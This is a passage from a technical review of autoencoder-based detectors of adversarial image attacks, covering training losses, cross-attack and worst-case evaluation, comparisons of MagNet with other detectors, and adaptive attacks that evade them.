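The new encoder turns the attacked image into a code, and the frozen decoder turns that code into a picture $\tilde{x}$, which should look clean. The frozen encoder reads the picture back into a code, and the new decoder tries to rebuild the attacked image. The loss asks both the image and the code to survive the trip:

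$$\|x_A - \hat{x}_A\|_2^2 + \|z_A - \hat{z}_A\|_2^2 + 0.001\,\mathrm{KL}.$$

At test time, only $E_A$ and $D_C$ remain, and $D_C(E_A(x))$ is the restored image.

This loss doesn't directly reward removing the perturbation, and it slightly penalises removal because $D_A$ has to recreate the attacked image from what is left in $\tilde{x}$. The penalty is tiny for small attacks. At the FGSM strength in the experiments, $\epsilon = 0.008$, leaving out the whole perturbation adds at most 0.000064 to the mean squared error. Any cleaning probably comes from the frozen decoder, which was trained only to produce clean images. The design therefore relies on much the same effect as an autoencoder trained only on clean images.

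The clean images came from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and the attacked training images came from CIFAR-10. The test images came from ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes. The experiments used seven attacks, but each training run used only one, so the results do not show what happens when the second autoencoder learns from several families together.

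The paper defines its measure as the share of correctly recovered pixels, which is neither detection nor classification accuracy, although the tables label the results "DR" and one passage mentions detection accuracy. When training and testing used the same attack, the average share was 70.1% over the seven attacks, ranging from 61.5% for BIM to 80.0% for PGD. On clean images it was 87.9%. Changing the attack between training and testing lowered most of the figures only slightly.

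These percentages are hard to interpret because the paper does not say how close a pixel must be to count as correct. It also omits the obvious baseline, the score of the attacked image before restoration. JSMA, for example, ran with $\gamma = 0.02$. If $\gamma$ is the largest share of the image that JSMA may change, as is usual, then at least 98% of the pixels were correct before restoration and only 72.4% were correct after the Lancaster design restored the image, so leaving the image alone would have scored higher. DRR, which Li and colleagues retrained for the comparison, averaged 71.0% including clean images, against 72.3% for the Lancaster design.

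### Restoration inside a detector

*UNICAD* (Lopez Pellicer, Giatgong and colleagues, 2024), from the same university, does combine restoration with detection. It compares the features of an incoming image with prototypes, which are typical training images of each class. If the similarity $\lambda$ to the nearest prototype falls below $\bar{\mu} - m\sigma$, the image goes to a restoring autoencoder. Here $\bar{\mu}$ is a running average of earlier similarities, $\sigma$ is their spread and $m$ is a chosen multiple. UNICAD then compares the restored image with the prototypes. If the restored image resembles a known class, UNICAD reports an attack and uses that class as the label. If the similarity stays low, UNICAD treats the image as the first example of a new class.

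The prototypes detect abnormal images, and the autoencoder helps to decide whether the cause is an attack or an unfamiliar object. Both can look abnormal to a detector, but restoration should make only the attacked image look normal. If the autoencoder fails to restore an attacked image, however, the system would add a new class for it, so a weak autoencoder could create many false classes.

UNICAD's autoencoder trains on clean images and on FGSM images at $\epsilon = 0.03$ and $\epsilon = 0.3$. Its loss combines three comparisons, with weights $\omega$:

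$$\omega_1\,\mathrm{MSE} + \omega_2\,(1 - \mathrm{SSIM}) + \omega_3\,(1 - \cos),$$

where SSIM measures similarity in brightness, contrast and structure, and cos is the cosine similarity between the features of the two images. In the published training formula, the attacked image appears where the clean target should be. Read literally, that would train the autoencoder to preserve the perturbation, so it is presumably a slip in the notation. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues chose two strengths of FGSM in the hope that the autoencoder would also handle other attacks, but both strengths belong to one family.

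### Adding a separation term

All of these losses reward restoration or correct classification, and none rewards a gap between the scores of clean and attacked images. A detection-oriented objective could add one. For $K$ attack families, let $x'_k$ be the version of $x$ produced by family $k$, with weight $w_k$. The general form is

$$\min_R\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\|x - R(x)\|_2^2 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\Big(\|x - R(x'_k)\|_2^2 + \beta\,\ell\big(s(x),\, s(x'_k)\big)\Big)\Big].$$

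This objective combines the ideas above, and none of these designs uses it as its loss. The first term preserves clean images, the second restores attacked ones, and $\ell$, weighted by $\beta$, separates the detection scores of the two.

One choice for $\ell$ is binary cross-entropy, which treats detection as a yes-or-no classification:

$$\ell = -\log\big(1 - p(x)\big) - \log p(x'_k), \qquad p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a\,s(x) - b)}}.$$

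Here $p(x)$ is the estimated probability that $x$ is an attack, and training learns $a > 0$ and $b$ along with the autoencoder. A margin loss, which works like DRR's hinge loss, is simpler:

$$\ell = \max\big(0,\; m + s(x) - s(x'_k)\big).$$

The margin loss can leave attacks hard to detect because it compares each image only with its own attacked version. A simple image could score 0.1 and its attacked version 1.1, while a cluttered image scores 5 and its attacked version 6. Both pairs satisfy a margin of 1, but no single threshold separates attacked images from clean ones. Cross-entropy avoids this by pushing all clean scores below a common value, $b/a$, and all attacked scores above it.

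The choice of score matters as well. If $s$ is the distance between input and output, separation can conflict with restoration. By the triangle inequality,

$$\|x' - R(x')\|_2 \;\le\; \|\delta\|_2 + \|x - R(x')\|_2,$$

so the score of an attacked image cannot exceed the size of the perturbation plus the restoration error. A CIFAR-10 perturbation of 8/255 in every colour value has an $L_2$ size of 1.74. If the separation term demands a score of 3, the restored image has to end up at least 1.26 away from the clean original. Training would then damage the restored image to make the attack easier to see.

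A score based on the classifier's predictions avoids most of this conflict, because restoring the right label also creates the disagreement that the detector measures. But the training attacks have to fool the classifier. If an attack leaves the label unchanged, the predictions should agree even after perfect restoration, and the separation term would train the autoencoder to alter an image that needs no correction.

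Literature searches in October 2026 found no autoencoder from 2025 or 2026 that trains on attacked images with both a restoration loss and a separation loss, although one may exist. The closest match by name is *A Joint Reconstruction-Triplet Loss Autoencoder Approach Towards Unseen Attack Detection*, which is about intrusions, such as denial-of-service attacks, into networks of connected vehicles. A triplet loss pulls the codes of two similar inputs together and pushes the code of a third, different input away. It could also be used to separate clean images from attacked ones.

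Other recent designs have part of the combination. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) measures detection for models that take both images and text. A sparse autoencoder describes its input with a large set of features, few of which are active at a time. The method uses attacked images to find the features that respond to attacks, then sets its detection threshold on clean images for a false-positive rate of 2%. *Autoencoder-based Denoising Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* (2025) measures only how much of an object detector's performance is recovered by denoising. Its single-layer autoencoder recovered part of the performance lost under one setting of Perlin noise, a smooth random pattern. The tests included no gradient-based attack.

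### Averaging the families or taking the worst

With several families, training needs a rule for combining their losses. Tramèr and Boneh compared two rules for classifiers, and both carry over to an autoencoder. If $L_k(x)$ is the loss on family $k$'s version of image $x$, the rules are

$$L_{\mathrm{avg}}(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L_k(x), \qquad L_{\max}(x) = \max_k L_k(x).$$

Suppose three families give losses of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.4 on an image. Training on the average loss, 0.6, gives each family a weight of one third. Training on the maximum loss, 1.4, uses only the third family. If training lowers that loss to 0.25 and the others don't change, the second family has the highest loss and the next update uses it instead. The maximum is chosen separately for each image, so one batch can still contain several families.

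Averaging suits a defender who expects a mixture of attacks. Taking the maximum suits one who expects the attacker to try every family on each image and keep whichever works best. The table shows the accuracy of classifiers hardened with each rule, without an autoencoder, on CIFAR-10 with $L_\infty$ and $L_1$ attacks.

| Training | Accuracy against the worse attack on each image | Average accuracy over both attacks |
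|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$ only | 16.4% | 44.9% |
| $L_1$ only | 53.1% | 60.0% |
| Both, averaged | 59.4% | 62.5% |
| Both, maximum | 61.1% | 64.1% |
| Limit if one model could match both specialists | 66.2% | 68.6% |

Including both families mattered far more than how the losses were combined. Taking the maximum loss was slightly better here even on average accuracy, which averaging the losses is supposed to favour. For $L_\infty$ attacks combined with rotations and shifts, averaging gave a slightly higher average accuracy, at 73.0% against 72.4%. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) warns that attacks with random restarts could lower these accuracies, because it found no mention of restarts in Tramèr and Boneh's paper. However, Tramèr and Boneh do describe using 20 restarts on CIFAR-10 and 40 on MNIST for their gradient-based attacks.

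Mixing worked much less well on MNIST. A classifier trained on $L_\infty$, $L_1$ and $L_2$ attacks seemed to resist all three, but its accuracy fell to 52% when the tests included attacks that don't use gradients. Tramèr and Boneh traced the problem to the first layer, which had learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold. Most MNIST pixels are black, and of the three attack types, only $L_1$ and $L_2$ attacks can raise them past that threshold, by concentrating the change on a few pixels. But the gradient is zero below the threshold, so gradient-based attacks can't use it to find those changes. The attacks used in training therefore failed, and training on them stopped making the classifier more robust.

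AdvAE trained on the same kind of $L_\infty$ attack, so its 82.7% against white-box CW on MNIST may partly reflect a search that missed existing adversarial examples. An autoencoder trained on several families could have the same problem if its loss on one family is low only because those attacks have stopped working. Occasional tests with a query-based attack would reveal this.

Taking the maximum can also misdirect training when the autoencoder restores images, because large perturbations tend to leave larger restoration errors. FGSM at $\epsilon = 0.3$ could then have the highest loss for almost every image, and training would neglect CW, whose small perturbations are harder to detect. Applying the maximum only to the separation term and averaging the restoration terms would focus training on the attacks that the detector is most likely to miss.

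### The costs of training on attacks

An autoencoder or detector can learn to rely on an accidental trace left by its training attacks. Tramèr and Boneh point out that rotated or shifted CIFAR-10 images are easy to spot because the attack fills the empty corners and edges with black pixels. A detector trained on them could score almost perfectly by checking the borders, and an attacker could defeat it by filling the gaps with a neighbouring colour. Training on more families makes such shortcuts less useful only if the families leave different traces. Leaving CW out of Defense-VAE's training more than halved its accuracy against CW, even though two kinds of FGSM remained. *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) similarly found that a detector without an autoencoder, trained on FGSM, did very well on related gradient attacks but less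 well on a more distant one.

The size of the perturbations is another source of bias. Defense-VAE used four values of $\epsilon$, but the smallest, 0.25, is about eight times the 8/255 commonly used on CIFAR-10. UNICAD covered a wider range with two strengths that differ by a factor of ten. Training on large perturbations risks missing small ones, and training on small ones risks false alarms. An earlier detector had these same problems, which MagNet was meant to avoid.

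Noisy clean images are a problem for any score based on the distance between input and output. An autoencoder that has learned to remove perturbations will probably also remove some camera noise, and the score rises by the amount it removes. If it removes both completely, noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 raises the score as much as an attack that changes every pixel by 0.03. Adding noisy images to the clean side of the separation term would train the detector to accept them. Comparing the classifier's predictions on the input and the output should also help, because random noise changes the predicted label much less often than an attack of the same size.

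Generating the attacks takes time as well. Defense-VAE uses twelve attacked versions of each of the 60,000 images in MNIST's training set, or 720,000 in total, and a third of them require a CW search. Li and Ji had to generate them only once. Attacks that are regenerated as the autoencoder changes have to run throughout training, which typically multiplies the computation by 10 to 30, according to the AdvAE paper. The computation also grows in proportion to the number of attack families. Taking the maximum does not avoid this, because every attack has to be run to find the worst one.

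## Testing on attack families left out of training

In *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins* (2017), a detector trained on FGSM images distinguished them from clean images with more than 99% accuracy. It missed JSMA images, as well as FGSM images with smaller perturbations than those in its training set. Later papers often report that their detectors catch "unseen" attacks, but they use the word for tests that vary widely in difficulty. The table separates four of these tests.

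| Test | Attacks in training | Attacks in the test | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same attack | PGD | PGD on new images | The detector recognises a familiar attack |
| Mixture | PGD, CW and JSMA | PGD, CW and JSMA, scored separately | One detector can cover several familiar attacks |
| Cross-attack | PGD | BIM, CW or another single attack | The detector carries over to that attack, which may be a close relative |
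| Left-out family | All families except sparse attacks | JSMA and other sparse attacks | The detector copes with a kind of change it has never met |

An autoencoder trained on attacked images needs a cross-attack or left-out-family test to measure how well it detects unseen attacks, whereas any test of one trained only on clean images already does this. The most detailed recent results from such tests come from four detectors that are not autoencoders. Each learns from labelled clean and attacked images, as an autoencoder with a separation term would, so both face the same pitfalls.

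### What counts as unseen

In *NeuroTrace*, Ben Hmida and Khan (2026) turn the protected classifier's activity on an image into a graph. The nodes are the channels and neurons that respond strongly, and the edges carry the weights between them. A second network then labels the graph as clean or attacked. They tested it on a CIFAR-10 classifier with six attacks. FGSM, PGD and Auto-PGD use the classifier's gradients. Square, SPSA and SIA are black-box attacks. SPSA estimates gradients from queries, and SIA is designed to produce examples that transfer between networks.

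The table gives the detector's accuracy on each attack under three kinds of training. In the last column, the detector was trained on black-box attacks when the test attack was white-box, and vice versa.

| Test attack | Trained on the same attack | Trained on all six | Trained on the opposite type |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 96.75% | 99.75% | 100.00% |
| PGD | 97.75% | 99.75% | 96.67% |
| Auto-PGD | 97.50% | 99.75% | 100.00% |
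| Square | 98.00% | 99.75% | 98.33% |
| SPSA | 98.50% | 100.00% | 98.33% |
| SIA | 99.00% | 100.00% | 98.33% |

Ben Hmida and Khan point out that the middle column does not test unseen attacks, because the detector has trained on every attack in it. They describe the result as robustness to multiple attacks and avoid calling it "attack-agnostic". Their evidence for transfer comes from the last column.

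The detector did better on FGSM after training on no white-box attack (the last column) than after training on FGSM itself. Chance may explain this, because the percentages in that column are consistent with tests on only 30 attacked and 30 clean images, compared with 200 of each in the same-attack tests. A detector that catches all 30 attacks could still have a true detection rate of about 90%. The paper also reports detection rates at 1% false positives for these tests, but with 30 clean images, one false alarm is already a rate of 3.3%.

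The choice of test also affects *NeuroTrace*'s comparison with CIGA, an earlier graph-based detector. CIGA is a one-class method that learns only what normal inputs look like, so it sees no attacks in training. *NeuroTrace*'s detection rate of 99.75% on FGSM, PGD and Auto-PGD matches its accuracy after training on all six attacks. If those are the same results, *NeuroTrace* had trained on the attacks used in the comparison, and CIGA's lower score of 90% on PGD is weaker evidence that *NeuroTrace* is the better detector.

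In *FeatureLens*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) reduce each image to 51 numbers. Fifty describe its frequencies, gradients, edges and texture, and the last is its distance from a reference set of normal images. A small classifier uses these numbers to label the image as clean or attacked. They used FGSM, PGD, CW and DAmageNet, a ready-made black-box benchmark based on ImageNet, and they claim 16 transfers in which the training and test attacks never overlap. Only 12 do meet that condition, each training on one attack and testing on another. The other four test on a "hybrid" set that contains all four attacks, including the one used in training.

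Including the hybrid tests changes the averages little. A small neural network trained on CW averages 94.6% accuracy with the hybrid set and 94.8% without it. A second experiment, on images that carry a "jailbreak" for models that read both pictures and text, may not test an unseen attack. Yang and colleagues present the attack as new and call the detector pre-trained, but they also split the jailbreak images into 80% for training and 20% for testing. If the detector trained on the 80%, it was tested on an attack it had already seen.

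### One gradient method or several families?

Even a true cross-attack test can be easy if the attacks resemble each other. *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* reports the largest recent table of such tests, with eight training attacks and eight test attacks on photographs of faces. Its detector builds on CLIP, a large network that matches images with text. Training leaves most of CLIP frozen and adjusts about 0.59 million parameters, which belong to a small layer added for the image features and a few vectors that stand in for words in the text prompts.

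The eight attacks are FGSM, BIM, PGD, FGSM with a random start, three versions of FGSM with momentum (MIM), varied inputs (DIM) and translation invariance (TIM), and TIPIM, which came from work on hiding faces from recognition systems. The paper calls all eight gradient-based, but its results separate TIM and TIPIM from the other six.

| Training attack | Accuracy on the other attacks among the six | Accuracy on TIM | Accuracy on TIPIM |
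|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the six | 99.5–99.9% | 98.4–99.6% | 94.5–98.3% |
| TIM | 98.3–98.5% | 99.8% (same attack) | 99.1% |
| TIPIM | 97.6–98.8% | 99.3% | 99.5% (same attack) |

Within the group of six, the detector performed about equally well whichever attack it was trained on. The 30 transfers among these attacks therefore add little evidence to one another, and they provide little information about attacks outside the group. For the detector trained on FGSM, the paper reports an average of 99.80% on other gradient-based attacks, but this average must exclude TIM and TIPIM. The average over all seven unseen attacks is 98.8%.

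The lowest accuracy, 94.47%, came from training on FGSM and testing on TIPIM. Accuracy is a poor measure here because few of the test images were clean. The reported accuracy and macro-F1, which averages the F1-scores for clean and attacked images, imply that only about 7% were, so a detector that flagged every image would have been right about 93% of the time. The CLIP detector did much better than that because it raised very few false alarms and missed only about 6% of the TIPIM images. A detector trained on TIPIM missed at most about 0.5%.

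Perturbation size mattered as much as the attack. The experiments used limits of 5/255 and 10/255. Accuracy for the same transfer was 99.67% in the second table, which apparently covers the larger limit. So the weakest result in the first table may be due more to the small perturbations than to TIPIM.

*NeuroTrace* has a similar problem with its attacks. Square and PGD search in very different ways, but all six attacks shared one $L_\infty$ limit of up to 0.3, about 15 times the smaller limit in the face experiments. A detector could learn to recognise any large change spread over the whole image, whatever attack produced it. Ben Hmida and Khan describe the limit as deliberately strong. Transfer between attacks is less surprising at this limit, and the results don't show how well the detector would transfer at 8/255.

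*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) comes closer to leaving an attack family out of training. Its detector also uses a frozen CLIP-style model, which is also the classifier under attack. The detector measures how well an image matches 70 general text prompts about subjects such as animals, vehicles and food. It summarises these matches in 43 numbers, including how much they change when the image is slightly shifted or blurred. A small network turns the numbers into a detection score. The network's loss combines cross-entropy with a margin, the two separation terms that could also train an autoencoder.

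This detector was trained on PGD alone and tested on four other attacks, using three datasets and three versions of the model. The table shows the average of the nine AUROCs for each attack, alongside the results of detectors trained on that attack.

| Test attack | Trained on the test attack | Trained on PGD | Lowest of the nine after PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 0.984 | 0.968 | 0.922 |
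| MI-FGSM | 0.978 | 0.950 | 0.924 |
| CW, $L_2$ | 0.981 | 0.945 | 0.904 |
| Flow | 0.996 | 0.928 | 0.901 |

The order roughly follows how similar each attack is to PGD. AutoAttack is a standard suite of four attacks: two versions of Auto-PGD, a minimum-distance attack and Square. It normally runs each attack only on the images that earlier ones failed to get misclassified, so against an undefended classifier most of its successes probably come from Auto-PGD. On one of the three datasets, Vashagh and Razavi-Far replaced the suite with a simpler iterative attack of 20 steps. MI-FGSM is an iterative gradient attack with momentum. The "AutoAttack" and "MI-FGSM" rows are therefore close to tests on the attack used in training.

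Flow bends the image with a smooth field of small shifts instead of adding noise. Of the four attacks, it was the easiest to detect for a detector trained on it and the hardest for one that was not, so the drop could not be predicted from the same-attack score. The chance that a clean image outranks an attacked one rose from 0.4% with training on Flow to 7.2% without it. An AUROC of 0.928 is still far above chance, so something the detector learned from PGD noise also applies to warped images.

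None of these four papers tests a sparse or $L_1$ attack on images, although EAD evaded MagNet and the early FGSM detector missed JSMA, among other attacks. A stronger experiment would group the attacks by perturbation measure and search method before training, then leave out one whole group at a time. Leaving out EAD but keeping CW would not count as leaving out a family, because the two attacks are so similar.

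### When the score transfers but the threshold does not

A detector can have a high AUROC but much lower accuracy in cross-attack tests. In *FeatureLens*, the small neural network trained on CW had an AUROC of 0.992 on DAmageNet but an accuracy of only 86.17%. It still ranked nearly all the attacked images above the clean ones, but the cut-off it had learned from CW misclassified many DAmageNet images or many clean ones.

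We can estimate how much a bad threshold lowers accuracy by assuming that the scores of clean and attacked images follow two normal distributions with the same spread. With an AUROC of 0.992, their means are 3.4 standard deviations apart. The best threshold is halfway between them and classifies about 95.5% of the images correctly, nine points more than the detector achieved. A defender can't find that threshold without examples of the new attack. However, a threshold set on clean images keeps the false-positive rate at the level the defender chooses, so the new attack affects only the detection rate.

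In the same paper, accuracy on the attacks used in training predicted little about accuracy on other attacks. Yang and colleagues compared *FeatureLens* with HSGL, which clusters the patterns of active and inactive units in the protected classifier. When training and test attacks matched, HSGL classified 98.1% to 98.9% of images correctly, slightly better overall than *FeatureLens* with a support vector machine, at 97.8% to 98.4%. In the transfer tests, HSGL's average fell to about 85%, while the support vector machine's stayed at about 97%. Yang and colleagues ran HSGL themselves, so its implementation may account for part of the gap.

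The ranking of their own classifiers also changed. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, beat the support vector machine on all four attacks in same-attack tests. Yang and colleagues also name it the best at transfer, but their table gives it an average accuracy of 95.2%, below the support vector machine's 96.9%. XGBoost has the higher AUROC, which means its scores separate unseen attacks from clean inputs better, but its thresholds classify them less accurately.

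A detector trained on attacks should also beat a score that needs no training. Vashagh and Razavi-Far include one, the classifier's highest class probability, and compare it with their detector's same-attack results. Comparing it with the cross-attack results is fairer, because the untrained score isn't fitted to any attack. The score did better than the PGD-trained detector in 10 of the 36 transfers, including 8 of the 12 on Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes. It did much worse on CW images from CIFAR-10, with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.73. Autoencoder experiments should report the same baseline, because a more complex score is of little use if the classifier's confidence detects attacks better.

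### Averages and worst cases

Cross-attack tables invite averaging, but an attacker has no reason to send an even mixture of attacks. Suppose that a detector catches 99%, 98%, 97%, 96% and 20% of the images from five attacks. The average detection rate is

$$\frac{99 + 98 + 97 + 96 + 20}{5} = 82\%,$$

which sounds respectable, although four out of five images from the last attack get through. If a paper adds five more variants of PGD, each detected 98% of the time, the average rises to 90% and the attacker's best option is just as good as before.

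*MEAD* (2022), a framework for evaluating detectors, uses a stricter measure. It creates several attacked versions of each image and counts the detection as successful only if the detector catches them all. With $x'_k$ for the version of $x$ from attack $k$, an image is protected if

$$\prod_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}\big[s(x'_k) > \tau\big] = 1.$$

A single missed version makes the product zero. The detectors tested in *MEAD* did poorly by this standard.

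The result depends on which images the detector misses, something that separate detection rates do not reveal. Take 100 images and two attacks, each detected on 90 of them. If the detector misses images 1 to 10 under the first attack and images 11 to 20 under the second, only 80 images are protected. If it misses the same ten under both, 90 are protected. In general, with detection rates $r_1, \dots, r_K$,

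$$1 - \sum_{k=1}^{K}(1 - r_k) \;\le\; \text{share protected} \;\le\; \min_k r_k,$$

where a negative lower bound counts as zero. For the five attacks with an average of 82%, between 10% and 20% of the images are protected.

Adding close variants of one attack affects this measure much less than it affects an average, since a detector tends to miss the same images under each variant. Adding a different kind of attack can lower the share sharply. The share can only stay the same or fall as attacks are added, so a fair comparison of two detectors requires the same list of attacks. Otherwise, a detector tested on three attacks will tend to look safer than one tested on ten.

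*MEAD*'s rule corresponds to an attacker who can find out, for each image, which version will pass. If the first alarm locks the attacker out, they may have to commit to one attack in advance. The better guide is then the lowest detection rate for any single attack, 20% in the example. Neither measure gives an upper limit on how often attacks outside the list, including new ones designed against the detector, could succeed.

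AUROC is hard to combine with worst-case figures, because each attack's curve is computed over varying thresholds, while a real detector has to use one threshold for all attacks. A paper can report the AUROC for each attack alongside a worst-case figure, the share of images protected at one false-positive rate. An autoencoder with several scores, such as MagNet, should be treated as one detector, so its total false-positive rate has to include false alarms from every score.

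A detector trained on the average loss over several attack families may still do well in the worst case, as Tramèr and Boneh's classifiers did, so the choice of training loss does not determine whether to report average or worst-case performance.

### MagNet in shared comparisons

Few studies test an autoencoder detector and other detectors on the same attacked images. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) does so with MagNet, labelled "MN" in its tables. The paper's own detector compares an image's neighbours in the classifier's feature space with its neighbours after a transformation that rounds pixel values to prime numbers. It measures the mismatch with the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which compares the shapes of two sets of points in different spaces.

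The table shows how accurately each detector labels images as clean or attacked, for a ResNet-18 classifier on CIFAR-10. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an image's features lie from the average for each class, and MetaAdvDet is designed to learn to detect new attacks from very few examples.

| Attack | MagNet | Feature Squeezing | Mahalanobis | MetaAdvDet | Kaul and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
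| PGD | 81.0% | 74.4% | 91.3% | 51.1% | 97.8% |
| AutoAttack | 74.1% | 82.7% | 68.9% | 52.0% | 97.9% |
| Auto-PGD | 73.6% | 81.4% | 68.3% | 50.2% | 97.6% |
| Patch | 57.3% | 67.8% | 86.4% | 50.7% | 98.0% |
| CW | 56.7% | 86.0% | 73.6% | 51.4% | 97.0% |
| Rotation and shift | 54.9% | 74.4% | 78.1% | 41.1% | 96.8% |
| Universal perturbation | 47.9% | 53.7% | 66.4% | 50.7% | 97.8% |
| FGSM | 44.7% | 60.9% | 73.8% | 49.6% | 98.0% |
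| Square | 44.4% | 88.5% | 89.2% | 51.0% | 97.6% |
| Average of all 13 attacks | 56.3% | 67.4% | 69.1% | 49.6% | 96.3% |

MagNet ranks third among the four older detectors. It detected some adversarial examples from PGD and related attacks, but almost none from FGSM or Square. This supports the low detection rates for FGSM that Liu and colleagues measured in 2022. A table of results for each attack is much more informative here than the average, because it shows which attacks an attacker would avoid.

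Detection also depended on the protected classifier. MagNet's F1-score for PGD was 0.78 with ResNet-18 but 0.01 with a vision transformer, a newer type of classifier, where it caught hardly any of the attacks. An autoencoder's results on one classifier therefore may not apply to another, even for the same attack and dataset.

These figures leave out MagNet's reformer. Aldahdooh and colleagues also tested only MagNet's detectors when they compared eight methods. MagNet dates from 2017, and neither comparison includes later autoencoders, such as the prediction-matching design and DAFAR, which may rank higher or lower.

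A fair comparison of detectors counts only successful attacks, matches the perturbation sizes, sets each detector's threshold to give the same false-positive rate on clean images, and keeps the test attacks out of training and tuning. Failing to meet any one of these conditions can change how the detectors rank.

Attacks often fail to make the classifier give a wrong label. In Aldahdooh and colleagues' experiments, the CIFAR-10 classifier still labelled 52.6% of the images correctly after rotations and shifts, and the MNIST classifier still labelled 77.0% correctly after FGSM at 32/255. Including those images in a test would penalise a detector that compares predictions, because there may be no wrong prediction to find. Kaul and colleagues' list includes a mild blur, a fixed rotation of 8 degrees, random changes to five pixels and noise in the frequency domain. These are closer to ordinary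 corruption than to a search for a wrong label. All four older detectors scored between 48% and 53% on them, which may be reasonable if the classifier still labelled most of the images correctly.

Matching perturbation sizes matters because larger changes are generally easier to detect. In the *FeatureLens* jailbreak experiment, accuracy rose from 86.8% at a perturbation limit of 16/255 to 98.2% with no limit. A comparison should state the limit for attacks such as PGD. For CW and DeepFool, it should report the distances the attacks needed, along with CW's confidence setting.

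The detectors' thresholds differed in both comparisons. Kaul and colleagues set MagNet and the Mahalanobis detector to flag 15% of clean training images, but allowed Feature Squeezing 20%. Aldahdooh and colleagues allowed MagNet 1% on MNIST and 5% on the other datasets, but allowed two of its rivals 10%, which favours those rivals on detection rate. A fair comparison also needs the same numbers of clean and attacked images in each test. Kaul and colleagues report that MagNet had 57.3% accuracy on patches and an F1-score of 0.03 for the same attack. A single test with equal numbers of clean and attacked images cannot produce both results, so their two tables must use different data or settings.

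The detectors also differed in whether their training included attacks. For the review, Aldahdooh and colleagues trained two of the eight detectors on the same attack used to test them, and a third on PGD at six strengths. They trained MagNet and the remaining four on clean images only. Ranking the detectors by detection rate would therefore mix same-attack, cross-attack and clean-only results. Kaul and colleagues' detector ends in a support vector machine trained on both clean and attacked images, with settings chosen by grid search, whereas MagNet has only a threshold set on clean data. Designers can still use attacks to choose an autoencoder's code length or detection score, provided the final test uses different attack families.

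## Attackers who know the detector, and training against them

The transfer tests used attack families left out of the detector's training, but these attacks were designed only to fool the classifier. Detecting every one of them would still be weak evidence that the detector works against an attacker who also tries to lower the detection score.

Security would require much more. For an image $x$ with correct label $y$, consider every allowed change that makes the classifier wrong. A detector with threshold $\tau$ protects the image only if the lowest score among all of them stays above the threshold:

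$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon,\; f(x+\delta) \neq y} s(x+\delta) > \tau.$$

Each fixed attack checks only one point in this set. PGD picks a point where the classifier's loss is high and CW picks one close to the original image, but neither minimizes the detection score. An adaptive attack searches for the point with the lowest score. If it finds one below the threshold, the image is unprotected, but failing to find one doesn't prove the image is protected, because the search may have been poor.

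MagNet stopped most CW examples, but it failed when Carlini and Wagner aimed the same attack at copies of it. The white-box test of the prediction-matching autoencoder did not include an attack of this kind, because it did not try to lower the detector's score.

### Ten detectors in 2017

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) ran targeted attacks on ten detectors from seven papers, with attackers who had zero, limited or perfect knowledge of the detector. The limited-knowledge attacker had to train a substitute detector on other data. Besides the success rate, Carlini and Wagner measured the average $L_2$ size of the perturbation, because a detector that cannot stop attacks may still make them more visible.

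Even against the zero-knowledge attacker, six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had reported. All ten failed against the perfect-knowledge attacker. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. The table shows four of the detectors.

| What the detector uses | Dataset | Zero-knowledge CW attack | Average $L_2$ size without detector | Average $L_2$ size needed to evade it |
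|---|---|---|---|---|
| An extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | MNIST | 98.5% detected | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| A second network that looks at the image | MNIST | 98% detected | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| A second network that looks at hidden layers | CIFAR-10 | 81% detected, with 28% false positives | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| How common the image's last-layer features are | MNIST | Detected | 2.05 | 3.81 |

The detector in the second row comes from *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*. It caught 98% of the attacks that ignored it but none of the attacks that took it into account, which needed about 13% more perturbation. The hidden-layer detector had caught 99% of FGSM and JSMA images, so its poor result against CW also shows how much testing with a weak attack can overstate a detector's performance.

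Only the feature-density detector forced attackers to change images in ways that people might notice. On CIFAR-10 it failed even without an adaptive attack, because 80% of the adversarial examples had features more typical of their new class than the original image's features were of its own class. Detectors that score the likelihood of a latent code rely on a similar assumption, that attacked images have less likely codes.

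None of the ten detectors was an autoencoder in the usual sense, but three relied on principal component analysis, which can compress an image and rebuild it as a linear autoencoder does. One of the three separated attacked MNIST digits from clean ones because the border of a clean digit is almost always black, and attacks leave faint grey pixels there. On CIFAR-10, which has no such borders, the difference disappeared. In another experiment, Carlini and Wagner rebuilt each digit from its main components before classifying it. The classifier was still 99% accurate with as few as 25 components, but it was no more robust than an ordinary convolutional network.

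The experiments also show how easily an adaptive attack can fail because of a flaw in the attack rather than the strength of the detector. One detector switches off random parts of the classifier and measures how much the prediction varies. When Carlini and Wagner first attacked it with full knowledge of how it worked, it still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. Had they stopped there, it would have looked fairly robust. They traced the failure to their loss function, whose values were poorly scaled for the search, and changed their approach. In their experience, the most obvious loss function often made a detector look much stronger than it was.

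An attacker does not need the detector's weights. Carlini and Wagner split the training data in half, trained one copy of the extra-class defence on each half and attacked only one copy. The attack succeeded on the other copy 98% of the time, the same rate as against an unprotected classifier, with 4% more perturbation.

### Pushing reconstruction error in the attacker's favour

In experiments from August 2026, Demchenko and colleagues attacked detectors that use autoencoder reconstruction error for a different task, deciding whether a picture is a photograph or the output of an image generator. Many generators contain an autoencoder, which tends to rebuild the generator's own pictures more accurately than real photographs. These detectors therefore treat a *low* reconstruction error as a sign of a generated image, the reverse of MagNet's rule.

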